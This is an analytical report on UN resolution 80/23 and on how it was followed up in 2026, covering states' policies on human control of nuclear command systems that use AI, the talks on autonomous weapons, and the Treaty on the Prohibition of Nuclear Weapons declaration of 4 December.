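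Resolution 80/23 did not set up any meeting, so delegations that wanted to discuss nuclear command had to raise it in June at a meeting on a much wider subject, held under resolution 80/58. The June exchange is therefore weak support for Mennesson and Harjani's January 2026 claim that 80/23 established "a key platform for ongoing multilateral dialogue" on human control of nuclear command.

### Have the nuclear-weapon States published policies?

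In operative paragraph 2 of resolution 80/23, the Assembly urged "those nuclear-weapon States that have not yet done so" to adopt and publish policies on human control. It is unclear whether any of the five has published a policy in response. Several had already made public statements, and the wording allows them to argue that they need do nothing more.

That argument is only partly convincing, because the existing statements meet some parts of the request better than others. Under the request, a policy should affirm human control and oversight of command systems that integrate AI, rule out systems that initiate a decision on nuclear use by themselves, and put the principle into practice.

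The United States voted against the resolution but can reasonably claim to have met part of the request. The 2024 law that Kimball cites is public and deals specifically with AI, but it protects human action only in carrying out the president's decisions. The broader American promise of 2022 does not mention AI.

In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the American "in the loop" promise to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an obvious example of the "relevant forums" that the Assembly wanted states to inform. But the United States had made the promise before the resolution, so repeating it is poor evidence that the resolution changed American policy.

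France and the United Kingdom can also rely on the 2022 promise. Letting a machine start a launch by itself would clearly violate it, but the promise does not specify how human control works in practice, such as who can overrule a program and when.

China's 2024 affirmation is too narrow to meet the request, which also concerns control and oversight of the systems. Russia has the weakest claim to have met it, since its 2025 letter to the Secretary-General was about weapons in general.

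### Nuclear command on the agenda of the 81st session

Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said 128 delegations had addressed AI in the 81st session's general debate in September, up from five delegations four years earlier. But the themes in Xinhua's account of his remarks are public services, science, development and the governance of AI, so the figure does not show that governments had become more interested in nuclear command.

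Governments may submit a draft under an agenda item but do not have to. Mexico and its partners could have proposed a full resolution, or a short procedural decision to carry the item over to a later session. If nobody proposed either, the item would lapse and a government would have to ask to have it put back on the agenda. Any draft would have a number beginning A/C.1/81/L. and would appear in the First Committee's report on "General and complete disarmament".

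In a new draft, changes to a few phrases would show how far the sponsors had moved:

- Replacing "nuclear-weapon States" with "nuclear-armed States" in operative paragraph 2 would extend the request for published policies to India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.
- Removing "voluntarily" would make the request to inform other states firmer.
- A paragraph on how AI could improve early warning would answer the main complaint of France, the United Kingdom, the United States and India.
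- A request for a report or a meeting would provide the follow-up that Switzerland found lacking in 2025.

Belgium, Canada and Japan are the US allies most likely to support a revised resolution, because all three voted in 2025 to return to the subject and then abstained on the resolution as a whole.

### Autonomous weapons and military AI in 2026

Talks on autonomous weapons moved faster in 2026 than in earlier years. On 5 September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A definition of these weapons has little bearing on nuclear command, because most of nuclear command does not involve selecting or engaging targets.

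Russia and the United States continued to resist strict rules. In October both rejected a ban, according to *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons* (Kitson, 2026), which attributes the Russian position to Oleg Postnikov, a senior arms control official at the foreign ministry. A month later, *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (Euronews, 2026) reported that Russia was delaying UN talks on regulating these weapons.

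On 21 November governments in Geneva nevertheless agreed to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draw up the text, and governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

The General Assembly's own resolution on autonomous weapons kept its broad support. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reports 163 states in favour in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2025 resolution received 156 yes votes in committee and 164 in the plenary, so support rose by seven if the new figure is from the committee vote and fell by one if it is from the plenary. The votes of the nine nuclear-armed states in 2026 are not known.

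It is also unclear whether the Assembly adopted a new resolution on military AI in general and, if so, whether it mentioned nuclear command for the first time. The June exchange had made a follow-up to 80/58 likely, since most participants wanted to continue the consultations and South Korea, one of the resolution's two main sponsors, was already asking for ideas.

### Japan's nuclear resolution

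Japan's annual disarmament resolution was another possible place for wording on AI. Japan had abstained on Mexico's draft in 2025, but earlier that year it had called on Russia and China to match the 2022 promise on human control. Japan could have put that request to the Assembly by adding a sentence to its own resolution, without adopting Mexico's wider demand.

The First Committee adopted Japan's text on 27 October 2026 by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. The plenary adopted it on 3 December by 148 to 6, with 23 abstentions, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *我が国核兵器廃絶のための決議案の国連総会本会議での採択* (2026). The ministry's short announcement does not mention AI, but that is little evidence of whether the resolution does.

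Burundi, China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Russia and South Africa cast the seven votes against Japan's text in committee, according to the Japanese news site report *日本の核廃絶決議案、国連第一委で150か国の賛成で採択 中ロなど7か国が反対* (春夏冬, 2026). Four of the seven have nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had all voted against resolution 80/23, did not oppose Japan's text.

This suggests that Japan would have a better chance than Mexico of winning Western nuclear powers' support for wording on human control, but it might not win over the other nuclear powers. China objected in 2025 to the paragraphs on transparency in Japan's resolution, and a request to publish policies on nuclear command would raise the same issue. South Africa's vote shows that Japan can also lose states that want faster disarmament, though South Africa's reasons for voting no are not known.

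The 2026 texts of the New Agenda Coalition and India might also have included wording on AI, but this too remains unestablished.

### The appeal of 4 December

On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. The call appeared in the declaration of the treaty's first review conference, held over a week at the UN in New York. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the declaration's warning about AI but paraphrases the call, so readers can compare the scope of the two texts but not all of their wording.

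| | Resolution 80/23 | Declaration of 4 December, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" | "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" |
| Technology | With or without AI | Warning covers AI and other new technologies |
| Human role | "human control and oversight" | Human control |
| States addressed | None specified in the demand; "nuclear-weapon States" in the request for policies | All nuclear-armed countries |
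| Strength | "demands" | Called on |

The most useful difference between the declaration and the Assembly's wording is that the declaration explicitly mentions early warning. Governments define nuclear command, control and communications differently, so listing early warning separately would make it harder for a government to argue that a missile-detection program falls outside the parties' concern.

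It is also clearer whom the appeal addresses, since it applies to all nine nuclear-armed states. But the Associated Press does not report a ban on systems that initiate a nuclear decision, or a request that these states publish a policy.

The report does not mention "oversight" either, and it is unclear whether the declaration uses the term "meaningful human control". In 2025, New Zealand said the treaty's parties demanded such control. If the declaration uses the term, the parties went further than the Assembly in saying what kind of control they want, although they would still have to explain what makes control meaningful.

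Both texts describe the danger as a possibility. The parties warned that the new technologies "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons" but, like the sponsors of 80/23, did not claim that AI had already made nuclear use more likely.

The parties placed more emphasis on disarmament. In the same declaration they said that immediately ending reliance on nuclear weapons in military and security doctrines "is imperative", and expressed alarm at the modernisation of arsenals. In 80/23 the Assembly asked for human control "pending the total elimination" of the weapons but did not tell states to stop relying on them in the meantime. The declaration therefore better addresses Zimbabwe's worry that a demand for human control could be read as approving nuclear use as long as a human decides on it. It would also be harder for umbrella states to accept, since their security policies depend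 on nuclear weapons.

The appeal does not show that support for human control had spread to new states. More than 50 of the treaty's parties had already voted for Mexico's draft in 2025. The Associated Press attributes the appeal only to the 75 parties, although 26 signatories that have not ratified the treaty and 46 observer states also attended the conference.

All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons argued that it had influenced them anyway. She pointed to a new British inquiry into veterans of the country's nuclear tests and to a French law that had just widened compensation for test victims. Both concern the consequences of past tests, so they are not evidence that the conference affected how these governments control their weapons.
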